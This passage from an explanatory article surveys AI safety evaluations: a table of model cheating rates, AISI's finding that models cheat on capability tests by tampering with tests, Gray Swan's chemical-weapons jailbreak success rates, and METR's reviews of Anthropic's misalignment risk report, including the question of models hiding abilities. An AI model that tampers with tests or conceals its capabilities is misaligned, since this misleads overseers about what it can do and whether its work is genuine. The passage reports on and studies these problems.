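| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, so high capability doesn't require frequent cheating. The table can't show that capability reduces cheating, though, because the seven lowest rates among the 20 models tested all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have trained harder against it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's own capability tests. According to CyberScoop, a news site, AISI's researchers found no relation between a model's capability and its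 tendency to cheat, and they suspect training and alignment techniques are responsible.

Cheating also distorts capability scores. Suppose a model honestly solves 70 of 100 programming tasks and passes ten more by tampering with the tests, for a score of 80%. If its developer then trains it not to cheat, the score falls to 70%, which looks like an alignment tax of ten points although the model has lost no skill. Counting only honest solutions fixes this, but AISI's results suggest that many published scores may need such a correction.

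Safety scores are similarly incomplete without rates of wrongful refusal. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. A model could achieve a low rate by refusing harmless chemistry questions as well, so these figures alone can't show which model better balances safety and helpfulness.

### Low risk because of limited capability

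Benchmarks also don't measure how much harm a model could do if it misbehaved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

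METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

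On this view, safety and capability conflict in a way that the alignment tax doesn't measure. Making the model more capable would weaken the main reason for thinking it safe, even if it did as well or better on every safety benchmark. This conflict depends on the available evidence, and better ways of detecting misalignment or containing a misaligned model could ease it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions.

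In November METR published a review, this time of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, based on much wider access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it redacted the evidence because the information could help other companies develop AI faster.
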